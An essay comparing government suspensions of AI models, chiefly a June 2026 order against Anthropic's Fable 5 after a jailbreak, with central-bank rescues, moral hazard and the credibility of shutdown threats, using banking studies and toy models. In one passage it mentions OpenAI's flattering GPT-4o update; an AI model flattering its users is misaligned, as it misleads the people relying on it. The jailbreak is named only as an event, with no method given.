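Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, drew on the panic in *Lombard Street* (1873). He advised central banks to lend freely during a panic, at a high interest rate and against good banking securities. The banker Henry Thornton had anticipated most of this in 1802, as Goodhart (1999) points out in *Myths About the Lender of Last Resort*. Thornton wanted relief to be limited enough that careless banks still suffered for their mistakes, but generous and quick enough to protect everyone else.

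The high rate was meant to discourage people who didn't need the money from borrowing. Bagehot wanted a rate above the one before the panic. Later writers often took him to mean a penalty above the current market rate, but Goodhart found no such advice in either author. In *Lender of Last Resort and Moral Hazard*, Goodhart and Lastra argue that strict penalties can make emergency lending unworkable, and they would apply them only after the lending has been in place for a time.

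Bagehot's test for a loan was whether the security was good. If a firm brought a bill that a reliable merchant was certain to pay, the Bank of England would get its money back even if the firm went bankrupt. Later readers turned this into a different rule, that a central bank should help banks that are illiquid (short of cash) but not insolvent (owing more than they own).

Goodhart objects that a central bank usually can't tell in time whether a bank is insolvent or only short of cash. Today a bank with good security can borrow from other banks. If it has to ask the central bank, it has probably run out of good security, and other lenders probably doubt that it is solvent. One exception occurred on 20 November 1985, when a computer fault left the Bank of New York able to pay for the government bonds it bought but unable to collect money for the ones it sold. The bank was plainly solvent,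 but the shortfall was too large for any one private lender, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York covered it overnight. Goodhart also accepts that some requests should be refused outright. Overend Gurney's seems to have been one, since its losses were large enough for a committee to find quickly.

### Evidence from a divided state

Economists have long disputed whether emergency lending could have saved banks in the Great Depression. Some blamed panic and a lack of cash, while others thought the banks failed because their borrowers could not repay, in which case lending would have done little good.

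*Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) studies a natural experiment in Mississippi, which was split through the middle between two Federal Reserve districts. The Atlanta Fed, in charge of the southern half, followed Bagehot's rule. The St. Louis Fed, in charge of the northern half, believed that credit should shrink in a recession and asked for $2 of a bank's best assets in exchange for $1 of cash. When panic reached Mississippi in December 1930, Atlanta rushed cash to banks and St. Louis did not.

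The table gives the percentage of banks that closed for at least a day and the percentage that were liquidated.

| Year to 30 June | Closed, Atlanta half | Closed, St. Louis half | Liquidated, Atlanta half | Liquidated, St. Louis half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, before the panic | 7.1% | 3.0% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| 1931, the panic year | 14.2% | 39.5% | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| 1932, after St. Louis changed policy | 14.9% | 11.8% | 7.9% | 8.1% |

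In the panic year, about 86% of banks in the Atlanta half stayed open throughout, against about 60% in the St. Louis half. The Atlanta half had done slightly worse the year before, and the gap nearly vanished once St. Louis adopted a similar policy in July 1931. The gap also appeared among banks close to the border, where local economies were similar and the same state examiners inspected most banks. It is hard to think of a cause other than the difference in policy that would fit this pattern.

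The examiners' records also bear on Goodhart's objection. In the St. Louis half, 37 of the 67 banks that closed during the panic had good assets, compared with only 3 of 12 in the Atlanta half. So a panic can close many sound banks, and the Atlanta Fed's lending seems to have kept most of those in its half open. The Atlanta Fed also made a profit, because the banks repaid their loans. Between 1929 and 1933, the number of wholesale firms fell by 18% in the Atlanta half and by 35% in the St. Louis half. The Atlanta Fed had stopped an earlier panic in Florida in 1929 by rushing in currency, according to *Arresting Banking Panics*.

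This is strong evidence about the direct effect of a rescue, but we can learn little from it about the expectation effect. Richardson and Troost found no sign that bankers or deposits had moved to the more generous district beforehand, and they suspect that many people didn't know the policies differed. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means we can't learn from Mississippi how banks behave once they count on a rescue.

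### Which bank intervention a shutdown resembles

A bank rescue keeps a firm running, but an AI shutdown stops a product, so it is more like an authority's decision to close a bank, usually at the owners' expense. The usual worry about rescues is that firms that expect one have less reason to be careful. A firm that expects closure has more reason to be careful, or to hide its problems.

Even a bank closure is not an exact match, because the June 2026 order left Anthropic in business and still selling its older models. Fable 5 also came back, so its suspension was more like the closures of Mississippi banks that shut during the panic and later reopened.

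A bailout is public support that spares a failing firm, its owners or its creditors some of their losses. The AI counterpart would be a public backstop for liability. Suppose a model caused $10 billion of damage and the law capped its developer's liability at $1 billion. If taxpayers covered the rest, the developer would keep the profits from the model while the public bore most of the risk.

Forbearance means leaving a firm in operation when the rules or the evidence justify intervention. For AI, it would mean leaving a dangerous model available, but it can be hard to identify. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models also found the software flaws that Fable 5 found. If those flaws were a good enough reason to take Fable 5 offline, the government was showing forbearance towards the weaker models. Otherwise, the flaws gave it no reason to intervene against any of these models, including Fable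 5.

Emergency lending is the part of a bank rescue that is hardest to match in AI. A developer with a faulty model rarely lacks cash, but it may lack testers, security engineers or time. An authority could lend it staff and expertise to keep the model available during repairs, perhaps with some uses blocked. Anthropic and government testers worked together in June, but only after the models had gone offline.

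| Action in banking | What it does | Nearest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency lending | Gives a bank cash until a panic passes | Temporary expert help that keeps a model available during a repair | Cash can end a panic, but a faulty model needs a repair that works |
| Bailout | Spares owners or creditors some losses | A public backstop that limits what a developer pays for harm | Money cannot undo some harms |
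| Temporary closure | Stops withdrawals until the bank reopens | A suspension | A bank conserves cash for its own depositors; a suspension may mainly protect outsiders |
| Permanent closure | Ends the bank's operation | A permanent shutdown | The developer usually survives and sells other models |
| Forbearance | Leaves a bank open despite the rules or the evidence | Leaving a model available despite evidence of serious harm | Without a published trigger, it is hard to tell from a judgement that the model is safe |

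In 1866, the Bank of England let a bad firm fail but protected the people who depended on the wider market. This suggests a useful approach for AI, since an authority can stop a dangerous model and make sure that its users have an alternative. After both the GPT-4o rollback and the Fable 5 suspension, users had an older model, which was enough for many purposes but not for work that needed the stronger one.

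AI officials also face a problem much like Goodhart's. They had a day or so to judge whether Amazon's jailbreak was a narrow fault or a sign that Fable 5's safeguards had failed generally, and the two sides still disagreed weeks later. Bagehot's answer was to require good security, so that the Bank would lose little if it lent to the wrong firm. AI officials have no such security, but they can reduce the harm from mistakes by restricting only the dangerous function, or by quickly restoring access for users they can vet, as the government did with Mythos 5.

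### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a fault in an AI model, a bank failure can happen because people expect it. In 1866 the expectation of lending was enough to end the panic, but no official statement could have repaired Fable 5's safeguards. Diamond and Dybvig's central result, that a credible guarantee can prevent the emergency altogether, therefore does not carry over to faults in AI systems. A credible threat might still prevent some faults, but it would do so by making developers more careful.

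The harm from a model may also be irreversible. Deposit insurance works well because depositors lose money, which the insurer can replace. If a model helps someone steal medical records or make a weapon, neither compensation nor a shutdown will undo the harm. Bank failures do lasting damage too, as Mississippi's wholesalers found, so the difference between banks and AI is partly one of degree. Still, the risk of irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting before the evidence is complete, and therefore for accepting more false alarms than a bank regulator would.

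An authority also has to be able to reach what it wants to close, and it can't reach a model whose weights are public. A threat to withdraw such a model might even cause something like a bank run, with people hurrying to download it while they still can. Authorities therefore have far more influence before a model's weights are public than afterwards.

Bank rescues and AI shutdowns also differ in who bears the losses from a mistake. A central bank that lends to the wrong firm may lose its own money, and Goodhart describes how concern about such losses has limited what central banks are willing to do. The officials who suspended Fable 5 had no comparable stake. If the alarm was false, the losses fell on Anthropic and its customers. Officials risk blame if they leave a dangerous model running, so their incentives may favour intervention.

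Finally, no AI authority has a central bank's long record. The Bank of England had faced panics in 1825, 1837–39, 1847 and 1857 before Overend Gurney failed, and the Atlanta Fed dealt with four between 1913 and 1929. Even a long record can leave people unsure. After the 1866 panic, the Bank's Governor said that everyone who offered proper security had received relief, and Bagehot argued in *Lombard Street* that this acknowledged a duty to support other banks. Many of the Bank's directors disagreed, including the former Governor Thomson Hankey, who called the idea "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached in the monetary or Banking world". AI developers have only a single order to go on, and officials gave conflicting reasons for it.

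## Moral hazard: whether a safety net makes developers less careful

The moral hazard that Henry Thornton wanted to limit in emergency lending may also affect AI developers. A developer may spend less on preventing faults if it knows that somebody will switch off a faulty model before the model does much damage.

### The argument and its premises

The argument needs all of the following to be true:

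1. Care costs the developer money or time, and the developer chooses how much to take.
2. One reason to take care is that the developer would pay for part of the harm from an incident.
3. An emergency intervention reduces that payment by stopping the harm early.
4. The developer expects the intervention when it decides how careful to be.
5. The intervention costs the developer less than it saves.

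People tend to forget that the moral hazard argument assumes the intervention shields whoever took the risk from loss. A bank bailout usually does, since the bank gets money, but an AI shutdown may not, since the developer loses sales.

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that developers take less care. The public could still be better off, because total harm can fall when incidents become more frequent but each does much less harm.

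### A model of care

A toy model illustrates how these effects trade off. A developer chooses a level of care *e* between 0 and 1, and the chance of an incident is 1 − *e*. Care costs *ke*²/2, so each extra bit costs more than the last. An incident does harm *H*, and the developer bears a share λ of it through lawsuits and lost customers.

Now add a backstop, which here means an emergency intervention that follows every incident. It removes a fraction *s* of the harm but costs the developer *L* in lost sales, repairs and reputation. The developer's expected cost is

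$$\frac{ke^2}{2} + (1-e)\,[\lambda(1-s)H + L]$$

One more unit of care costs *ke* and saves the amount in square brackets. The developer adds care until the two are equal, which gives

$$e = \frac{\lambda(1-s)H + L}{k}$$

Without a backstop, *s* and *L* are both zero and care is λ*H*/*k*. The backstop therefore raises care only if *L* is larger than λ*sH*, the part of the bill the developer no longer pays. The table gives three cases, all with *H* = *k* = 100.

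| λ | *s* | *L* | Care without backstop | Care with backstop | Expected harm without | Expected harm with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 70 | 16.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 70 | 10.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 10 | 22.4 |

In the top row, the backstop saves the developer 24 per incident and costs it 10, so care falls by almost half. Expected harm still falls by three quarters, because each incident now does 20 of harm instead of 100. If the intervention costs the developer 40, expected harm falls and care rises. The bottom row shows the case that critics of safety nets have in mind. Without a backstop, this developer would have paid for nearly all the harm and was very careful. A weak backstop, at no cost to the developer, more than doubles expected harm.

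With *H* equal to *k* and *L* at zero, a backstop raises expected harm only if λ is greater than 1/(2 − *s*), which is always at least one half. So in this model, a developer that bears less than half of the harm can't become careless enough to cancel the benefit of the backstop, because it wasn't very careful to begin with.

The model makes some assumptions that favor backstops, such as that the developer knows how well the backstop works. Suppose the developer in the top row believes that an intervention will remove 80% of the harm, but it really removes 20%. Care is still 0.16, and expected harm is 67.2, only slightly below the 70 with no backstop. If the developer also lost nothing from the intervention, care would fall to 0.06 and expected harm would rise to 75.2, so overrating a backstop can be worse than not having one.

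In the model, the authority also never intervenes against a developer that has had no incident. If it does so in a fraction *f* of such cases, a careful developer can lose *L* anyway, and only (1 − *f*)*L* of that loss gives it a reason to take care. In the middle row, if *f* is one half, that part of *L* falls from 40 to 20 and care falls to 0.26, below the level with no backstop. Suspending an AI model only because it is powerful has the same effect, since more care would not prevent the suspension. The model's power was one of the reasons officials gave for the Fable 5 order.

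Finally, *H* may not stay fixed. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical essay, compares safety measures to chalk that helps a climber get higher when she is certain to fall eventually, so that she falls further. If an AI system is sure to fail at some point, and its failure does more harm the more powerful it is, a measure that only postpones the failure makes things worse. The conclusion follows, but certain failure is a strong assumption. An emergency intervention is also more like a rope than chalk, because it limits the harm when a system fails. A developer that relies on it may still build more powerful systems than it otherwise would.

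### How banks behaved when they expected help

Moral hazard is hard to measure in banking because governments rescue banks that are already in trouble. Rescued banks would look risky even if no bank had counted on a rescue.

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, got around this by using German regional politics, which affects who gets rescued but should not affect how risky a bank's loans are. They estimated how likely each bank was to receive new capital if it got into trouble, and found that between 1995 and 2006, banks with better prospects of rescue got into trouble more often. A large rise in a bank's expectation of rescue (two standard deviations) raised its chance of serious distress from 6.6% to 9.4%.

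An earlier version, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), covers 3,517 banks and explains where the differences came from. Rescues were less common around state elections, for example, and more common in states that had rescued many banks before. Direct political influence on lending, especially at the savings banks that local governments own, probably doesn't explain the effect, which was somewhat larger when Dam and Koetter left out those banks.

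*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) examines what banks did after losing a safety net. The German state had guaranteed the debts of savings banks until the European Union ordered an end to the guarantees in July 2001. The order followed a lawsuit, not a financial crisis, so a crisis can't explain what the banks did next. Gropp and colleagues compared 452 savings banks with 877 other banks that had never had the guarantee. Unlike the other banks, the savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers.

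The changes were large. In the 2012 version by Gropp and colleagues, the average borrower's credit score improved by 7.7%, the average loan shrank by 17.5%, and the remaining customers paid 0.88 percentage points more interest. The banks that had gained most from the guarantee changed most. They changed when the loss of protection had barely begun, since the guarantee still covered most of their new debts until July 2005. Their extra caution also meant that some small firms lost their loans.

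The US evidence comes from the rescue after the 2008 crisis, when the Treasury put $205 billion into banks through its Capital Purchase Program. In *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2014) found that, compared with banks that had applied and been turned down, the banks it helped looked safer on the ratios that regulators watch but became more likely to fail. According to Duchin and Sosyura's 2012 draft, the ratio of capital to assets at approved banks rose by 13.6% relative to the rejected banks, while their default risk rose by 21.4%. These banks bought riskier securities, sold safer ones, and approved more mortgages that were large for the borrower's income.

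Banks that won approval but never took the money increased their risk by a similar amount, which suggests that banks were responding more to a signal of future protection than to the cash. However, the Treasury did not choose banks at random, and it may have picked ones that were heading for trouble anyway. Duchin and Sosyura got similar results when they matched each approved bank with a comparable rejected one, and when they used banks' links to politicians on the House finance committees to predict approval. A later study covering 1980 to 2014, summarised in Esade's *Risky business*, also concluded that bailouts encourage risk-taking.

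The banks mostly moved into riskier assets within the same class, which the ratios don't reflect. An AI developer could similarly do well on the tests that officials check while spending less on dangers that nobody tests for.

### Silicon Valley Bank

When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the US government protected all their deposits, including those above the usual insurance limit of $250,000. The deposit insurer absorbed an estimated $16.7 billion of losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). Withdrawals from all but the largest banks slowed within a week. GAO, Congress's audit office, warned of moral hazard, but it relied on earlier research and could not tell what would have happened without the guarantee.

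There is better evidence on a lending programme the Federal Reserve set up at the same time. It lent to banks for up to a year against government bonds and similar securities, which it valued at face value even though their market prices had fallen. Officials meanwhile told banks to find other sources of funding and to practise borrowing from the Fed's regular lending window. Kandrac and Schlusche (2025) found in *Emergency Lending and Moral Hazard* that banks with more access to the programme did less of both.

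Banks that needed help might have been more likely to join the programme, so Kandrac and Schlusche looked for a difference in access that was close to accidental. Some banks had already left eligible securities with the Fed before the crisis and could join with a phone call, but had otherwise looked much like the rest. These banks prepared less for the next crisis, and their funding still differed from other banks' at the end of 2024, when almost nobody was still borrowing from the programme. Leaving ineligible securities with the Fed had no such effect.

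Kim, Kundu and Purnanandam (2024), in *The Economics of Market-Based Deposit Insurance*, studied banks that join a network and split large deposits among its members, so that insurance covers more of each deposit. The network banks lost fewer deposits after the 2023 bank failures. They also took more interest rate risk.

There is a fairly strong case that banks take more risk, or prepare less, when they expect help. But the help cost them little compared with failing. In the model's terms, *L* was small, so care should fall. Banks' response to a guarantee is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would respond to an intervention that takes its best product off the market.

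### Why a rescue can make a firm more careful

A firm with a good future has more to lose from a mistake. *Bank Bailouts* (Levy Yeyati and Cordella 1999, the working version of a 2003 article) uses this idea to show that some rescues reduce risk. In its model, the central bank commits in advance to rescue banks only in certain circumstances, such as after a shock to the whole economy. The promise makes survival more valuable to the banks, and this "value effect" outweighs the moral hazard.

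Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year. Each year there is a 10% chance that an outside shock closes it and a 5% chance that its own carelessness does. It will last about 6.7 years on average (1/0.15), so its future earnings are worth about $67 million, ignoring interest. If the government promises to save it from outside shocks, it will last 20 years on average and its future earnings will be worth $200 million. A careless mistake that closes the firm would then cost it three times as much.

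The promise has to be believable, and it can't also cover careless mistakes, or the firm would lose nothing by making them. Germany's savings banks were protected however they got into trouble, so the results of Gropp and colleagues show what happens when protection also covers carelessness, and they don't count against the value effect.

Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014) argue in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* that a bank has less reason to be careful if other banks' failures can bring it down anyway, so a rescue that protects it from those failures can make it more careful. The argument applies quite well to AI. After a serious incident at one developer, a government might suspend every model of similar power. A careful developer would then lose its business because of a rival's mistake, and would have less reason to be careful next time. Like the bank rescue, a promise not to suspend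 careful developers' models could encourage care.

Repullo (2005), in *Liquidity, Risk-Taking, and the Lender of Last Resort*, objects to the usual view of emergency lending for another reason. In this model, a bank picks the probability *p* that its investment succeeds. Safer investments pay less when they succeed, so the return *R*(*p*) falls as *p* rises. The bank owes its depositors 1, and its owners get nothing if the investment fails. They therefore choose *p* to maximise

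$$p\,[R(p) - 1]$$

Suppose depositors then withdraw some money early, and a central bank covers the gap only if the bank passes an inspection. A bank whose investment is going to succeed passes with probability *q*, so the owners now maximise *qp*[*R*(*p*) − 1]. Since *q* scales every option equally, the best choice of *p* is the same as before. If *R*(*p*) is 3 − 2*p*, for instance, the best choice is 0.5 with or without the central bank.

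The bank does keep less cash in reserve, because it can borrow in an emergency. Similarly, Kandrac and Schlusche (2023) found that banks with easy access to the Fed neglected their other sources of funding. An AI developer's equivalent of a cash reserve is its own ability to respond to an incident, with staff on call and a tested way to restore an older model. A developer that counts on government help could keep testing its models as thoroughly as ever and still let that ability decline.

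Repullo's more surprising result is that penalty interest makes the bank take more risk. If emergency borrowing adds 0.2 to what the bank must repay, the best choice of *p* in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The bank pays the penalty only if its investment succeeds, so the penalty reduces the reward for safe, modest success and makes a bigger gamble more attractive to the owners. All of this assumes that the bank can't change its risk after it gets the loan, which Repullo thinks is reasonable because a lender would watch the bank closely.

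### Which premises hold for AI developers

Being careful has commercial downsides for AI developers. The classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return also blocks more harmless coding requests, which annoys paying customers. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that safety research is expensive at the start and that much of its benefit goes to competitors, so a firm racing for customers will do too little of it.

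It is less clear that developers pay for much of the harm. Trout points to firms that are "judgment-proof", meaning their assets wouldn't cover the damage they might cause. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, of which it can pay at most 5%. If an emergency intervention had cut the harm to $200 billion, the developer would still have owed more than it was worth, so the intervention would have saved it nothing. The prospect of an intervention can't make this developer less careful by lowering what it expects to pay. Moral hazard of the kind in the model is therefore more likely with medium-sized accidents, which a developer could afford to pay for, than with catastrophes.

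Insurance doesn't currently fill the gap. Trout notes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and doubts that insurers will start covering them for AI developers unless the government acts. The hope of a government bailout, which Trout calls "charity hazard", could lower λ further.

Some developers lose much more from an intervention than others. Anthropic lost the use of its best public model for 19 days. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't do, the harm avoided was small, and *L* was far larger than λ*sH*. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day and left customers with a working model, so OpenAI probably lost much less. A developer that thinks it is too important to be shut down may expect to lose very little.

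Nobody seems to have measured whether AI developers take less care because they expect an emergency intervention. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra two months after the order against Anthropic, but it was following a framework it had first published in 2023, so the order may not have made it more careful. Better evidence would come from comparing how long developers test new models before and after June 2026. The comparison would need a control group of developers with little reason to fear a similar order, just as Gropp and colleagues used banks that never had a guarantee. Even a good study might be inconclusive because there are so few leading developers.

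### Making incidents cost the developer more

Strict liability rules would raise λ, but in the model this increases care much less once a good backstop exists. Without one, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.9 raises care from 0.30 to 0.90. With the backstop in the top row of the table, the same change raises care only from 0.16 to 0.28, because the backstop prevents 80% of the harm and nobody can sue over harm that didn't happen. Raising *L* by 12 would increase care by the same amount. A legislature could address this by fining developers for the harm an incident would probably have caused without the intervention, although a court would struggle to estimate it.

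Liability insurance at first makes the problem worse, since the insurer pays instead of the developer. It can help if the insurer monitors developers and charges careless ones more. In *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, Shoukry studied a change to US deposit insurance premiums that reached some banks before others. Banks that stood to save more on premiums by being safe were more likely to become or remain safe than similar banks that stood to save less. The change also led to some gaming of the rules.

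Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants the government to require developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialised insurer that the few leading developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. The jointly owned insurer would have reason to inspect its members and could refuse to cover reckless ones. Critics point to other industries where insurers charged too little to win customers, or even encouraged them to hide information. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but it would also have very few accidents on which to base its prices.

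Penalties raise *L* directly, and some evidence suggests they work. Dam and Koetter studied both the rescues of German banks and the actions supervisors took against banks. Warnings, which supervisors often used, did not weaken the link between expected rescue and risk. Fines weakened it on almost every measure of risk. Action against managers, such as blocking an appointment, cut the chance of distress by 0.62 percentage points from an average of 8%, but this effect disappeared with other measures of risk.

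A fine makes a developer more careful if the developer has the money to pay. But Repullo's argument suggests that a fine might push a struggling developer to release its next model early if it could pay only out of that model's profits. Otherwise, a fine is better than a long suspension that costs the developer the same amount, because the public gets the money and customers keep the service.

Rules can also reduce care if they apply to the wrong firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for one industry. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns 2, which the firms split equally, and each firm pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1. If a regulator requires the specialist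 to deliver at least 0.9, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to add all 0.9, which makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. Laufer and colleagues found that suitable standards for both firms avoid this.

Of these remedies, the US government has used only costly conditions for return against a leading AI model. It is uncertain how much Anthropic's new classifier and its promises to the government added to *L*, because some of the promised work was already under way. The classifier targeted the reported fault, so a developer that finds and fixes such a fault before release can avoid that part of the cost. The threat of renewed controls also gives Anthropic something to lose now that Fable 5 is available again.

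## Credibility: whether a threatened shutdown would be carried out

The threat of renewed controls makes Anthropic more careful only if the company believes the government would carry it out. Threatening a shutdown is easiest for a government before a model has many users. By the time officials have to decide whether to follow through, millions of people may depend on the model, and the developer knows this.

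### Why officials may not do what they announced

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained the problem with the example of a flood plain. Suppose the government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and announces that it will never pay for dams. People who believed this would build elsewhere. But builders expect that once the houses exist, the government will find the dams worth their cost. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out later.

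The mathematics is short if developers make one choice and an authority makes one. Developers first choose how much care *x* to take, based on the policy *π* they expect. Public welfare *S* depends on both. An official who decides afterwards can no longer change *x*, and so picks the policy at which ∂*S*/∂*π* is zero. The best policy to commit to in advance satisfies

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx}{d\pi} = 0$$

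An official who decides on a shutdown after developers have made their choice leaves out the benefit of making them more careful, because her decision can no longer affect that choice. Kydland and Prescott stress that this official need not be short-sighted. She may weigh all the future effects of her decision correctly and still leave that benefit out.

Governments sometimes overcome the problem, as they do with patents. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but few people want governments to cancel patents as soon as inventors have done the work. Patent law sets the terms in advance, and inventors rely on it.

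### When an authority would suspend a model

An authority that decides case by case will suspend a model only if the harm it expects to prevent is larger than the disruption:

$$qH > D$$

Here *q* is the chance that the model will cause the harm, *H* is the size of the harm, and *D* is the cost of the disruption. In an invented example, *q* is 0.1, *H* is $1,000 million, and *D* is $2 million for every million people who depend on the model. The expected harm is $100 million, so the authority will not suspend a model that more than 50 million people depend on.

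Suppose that when a fault appears in a developer's AI model, suspending the model would cost $120 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm, so officials leave it running. The developer expects this and takes little care, and a fault appears in 30% of years. The expected harm is $30 million a year. If the developer were certain that officials would suspend the model, it would take more care, and a fault might appear in only 10% of years. Suspensions would then cost an expected $12 million a year. The public is better off if officials always carry out the threat, even though each suspension costs $20 million more than the harm it prevents.

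The rule also rewards developers for becoming indispensable. A developer with 45 million dependent users can escape the threat by adding just over 5 million, or by making it harder for existing customers to switch. It may do so unintentionally, since a popular product gains users anyway. But officials would still suspend a model with 100 million users if they put the chance of harm above 20%, so growth protects a developer only from suspensions based on weaker evidence.

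A large user base protects a developer from suspension much less when the model harms its own users. If a fault has a 10% chance of costing each user $30, the expected harm is $3 per user. If suspending the model would cause $2 of disruption per user, the suspension is worthwhile however many users there are. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had a fault of this kind. The jailbreak of Fable 5 was different because a single attacker could do the same damage whether the model had a million other users or a hundred million.

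The June 2026 order is good evidence that the US government will suspend a new model, for which *D* is small. It is much weaker evidence that the government would suspend an established one. The threat to reimpose controls becomes less credible as more businesses rely on Fable 5.

This assumes that officials give full weight to the disruption a suspension causes. Since they don't bear the losses from a false alarm, they may suspend models more readily than the rule implies. But 50 million people who lose a service they use every day can complain to their representatives, so this effect is probably largest for models with few users.

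### Too many to fail

A firm can also escape a threat by getting into trouble at the same time as its rivals. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models two banks that each choose which of two industries to lend to. If one bank fails, the other can buy it and manage its loans well. If both fail, the only buyers left are outsiders who would manage the loans badly, and a rescue may then cost less than a sale. The banks therefore lend to the same industry, so that any failure hits both and the government rescues them.

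The regulator could discourage this by taking most of the owners' shares in any bank it rescues. But owners who keep only a small stake have little reason to run the bank well, which limits how much the regulator can take. The regulator could instead threaten to liquidate both banks, but nobody would believe the threat.

The temptation to copy other banks' lending is stronger for small banks, which usually can't buy a large bank that fails but have a better chance of rescue if they fail at the same time. A large bank gains by lending to a different industry, because it can buy a small bank that fails. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research showing that regional US banks followed 24 large banks in lending to less-developed countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. This pattern fits their theory, though they accept that bank managers also copy one another to protect their reputations.

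For AI, a shutdown threat can lose credibility when several developers share a flaw, perhaps because they use the same safety software or cloud supplier. Suppose three developers have 30 million users each. If the authority suspends one, its users can switch to a rival at a cost of 50 cents each, or $15 million in total. If all three have the flaw, suspending them all leaves 90 million people with no alternative and costs $180 million. The expected harm from the flaw may be $100 million in either case, because an attacker needs only one flawed model. The authority would therefore suspend a developer that had the flaw alone, but not all three if they shared it. Suspending only one of the three would achieve little, since the attacker could use the other two.

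Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that other companies' models could find the same vulnerabilities, which was partly an argument of this kind. The government suspended only Anthropic's models, perhaps because officials thought Mythos was more powerful than its rivals and did not see the problem as shared.

Developers seem unlikely to share a flaw on purpose. A developer with different safeguards could win customers from rivals that went offline, much as the large bank gains in the banking model. Small developers are a greater concern because they save money by building on a leading company's model or safety tools, and they have less reason to worry about a failure that would also take down the leading company.

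Falasconi (2026), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, places this model in a line of research that includes a 2012 paper by Farhi and Tirole. In this research, banks behave differently because authorities can't commit in advance. One result is collective moral hazard, in which a risk that would be foolish for one firm alone becomes fairly safe when every firm takes it, because the authority then has to protect them all.

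Whether a suspension would be carried out could depend on what the AI company's customers expect, much as a bank run depends on what depositors expect. If customers expect no suspension, most may not pay for a backup. A suspension would then be too disruptive to carry out, and any firm that did pay for a backup would have wasted its money. If customers expect a suspension, most may buy a backup, which makes a suspension much more likely and puts firms without a backup at risk of losing a service they depend on.

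### What investors learned from 2008

In March 2008 the US government helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns, but in September it let another, Lehman Brothers, fail, partly to convince investors that they could not count on rescues. Hett and Schmidt (2013), in *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations*, used the prices of 31 large US financial institutions to test whether this worked.

The test relies on the fact that a rescue usually protects a bank's lenders but not its shareholders. Over the weekend of the Bear Stearns rescue, the yearly cost of insuring the bank's debt fell by more than 3.5 percentage points, while its shares lost 90% of their value. Normally, the riskier a bank is, the more the price of its debt moves when its share price moves. If lenders see a chance *P* of rescue, this link weakens to 1 − *P* of its normal strength, so an 80% chance leaves it a fifth as strong.

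The table shows how strongly the link depended on three measures of a bank's risk, with the level before the Bear Stearns rescue set to 100.

| Measure of risk | Before Bear Stearns | Between the two events | After Lehman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a very large fall in the share price | 100 | 90 | 21 |
| Expected swings in the share price | 100 | 106 | 21 |
| Reliance on short-term borrowing when it is expensive | 100 | 73 | 17 |

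The changes after Bear Stearns could be due to chance, except among investment banks, where the first two measures stopped mattering almost at once. Bear Stearns was the first investment bank to receive such a rescue, so investors may have concluded that the government would now protect others like it. After Lehman, the link fell to about 21% of its earlier strength across the whole sample. The method measures changes in expectations rather than their level, but if investors had initially put the chance of rescue at 50%, this drop would mean they now put it at about 90%. Companies outside finance showed no comparable change.

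People expected more rescues after the government refused to save Lehman. The panic that followed showed how much damage a refusal could do, and the government soon rescued the insurer AIG and set up a large support programme for banks. The refusal and these rescues came so close together that Hett and Schmidt could not separate their effects.

The published version, *Bank rescues and bailout expectations* (Hett and Schmidt, 2017), also found that bailout expectations peaked after Lehman's bankruptcy. According to Goethe University's *The Erosion of Market Discipline During the Financial Crisis*, they had begun to rise in August 2007 and returned to their earlier level after the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform, became law in July 2010. In Falasconi's model, by contrast, the perceived chance of rescue was about 94% before 2008 and fell around the time of the bankruptcy.

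The dispute leaves it unclear whether one refusal can make later threats credible. What happens afterward probably matters as much. If the government suspended a model that many hospitals used, then restored it two days later because of the disruption, with the fault still unfixed, developers would have good reason to doubt the next threat. Fable 5 came back on better terms for the government than that, although a developer might still conclude that a suspension will last only a few weeks.

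### Developers' promises to stop themselves

A developer's own promises can also be time-inconsistent. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It removed this commitment in February 2026, when it updated its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios reported that Anthropic argues in the new policy that one developer pausing while others continued without strong protections could result in "a world that is less safe". In June, Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026).

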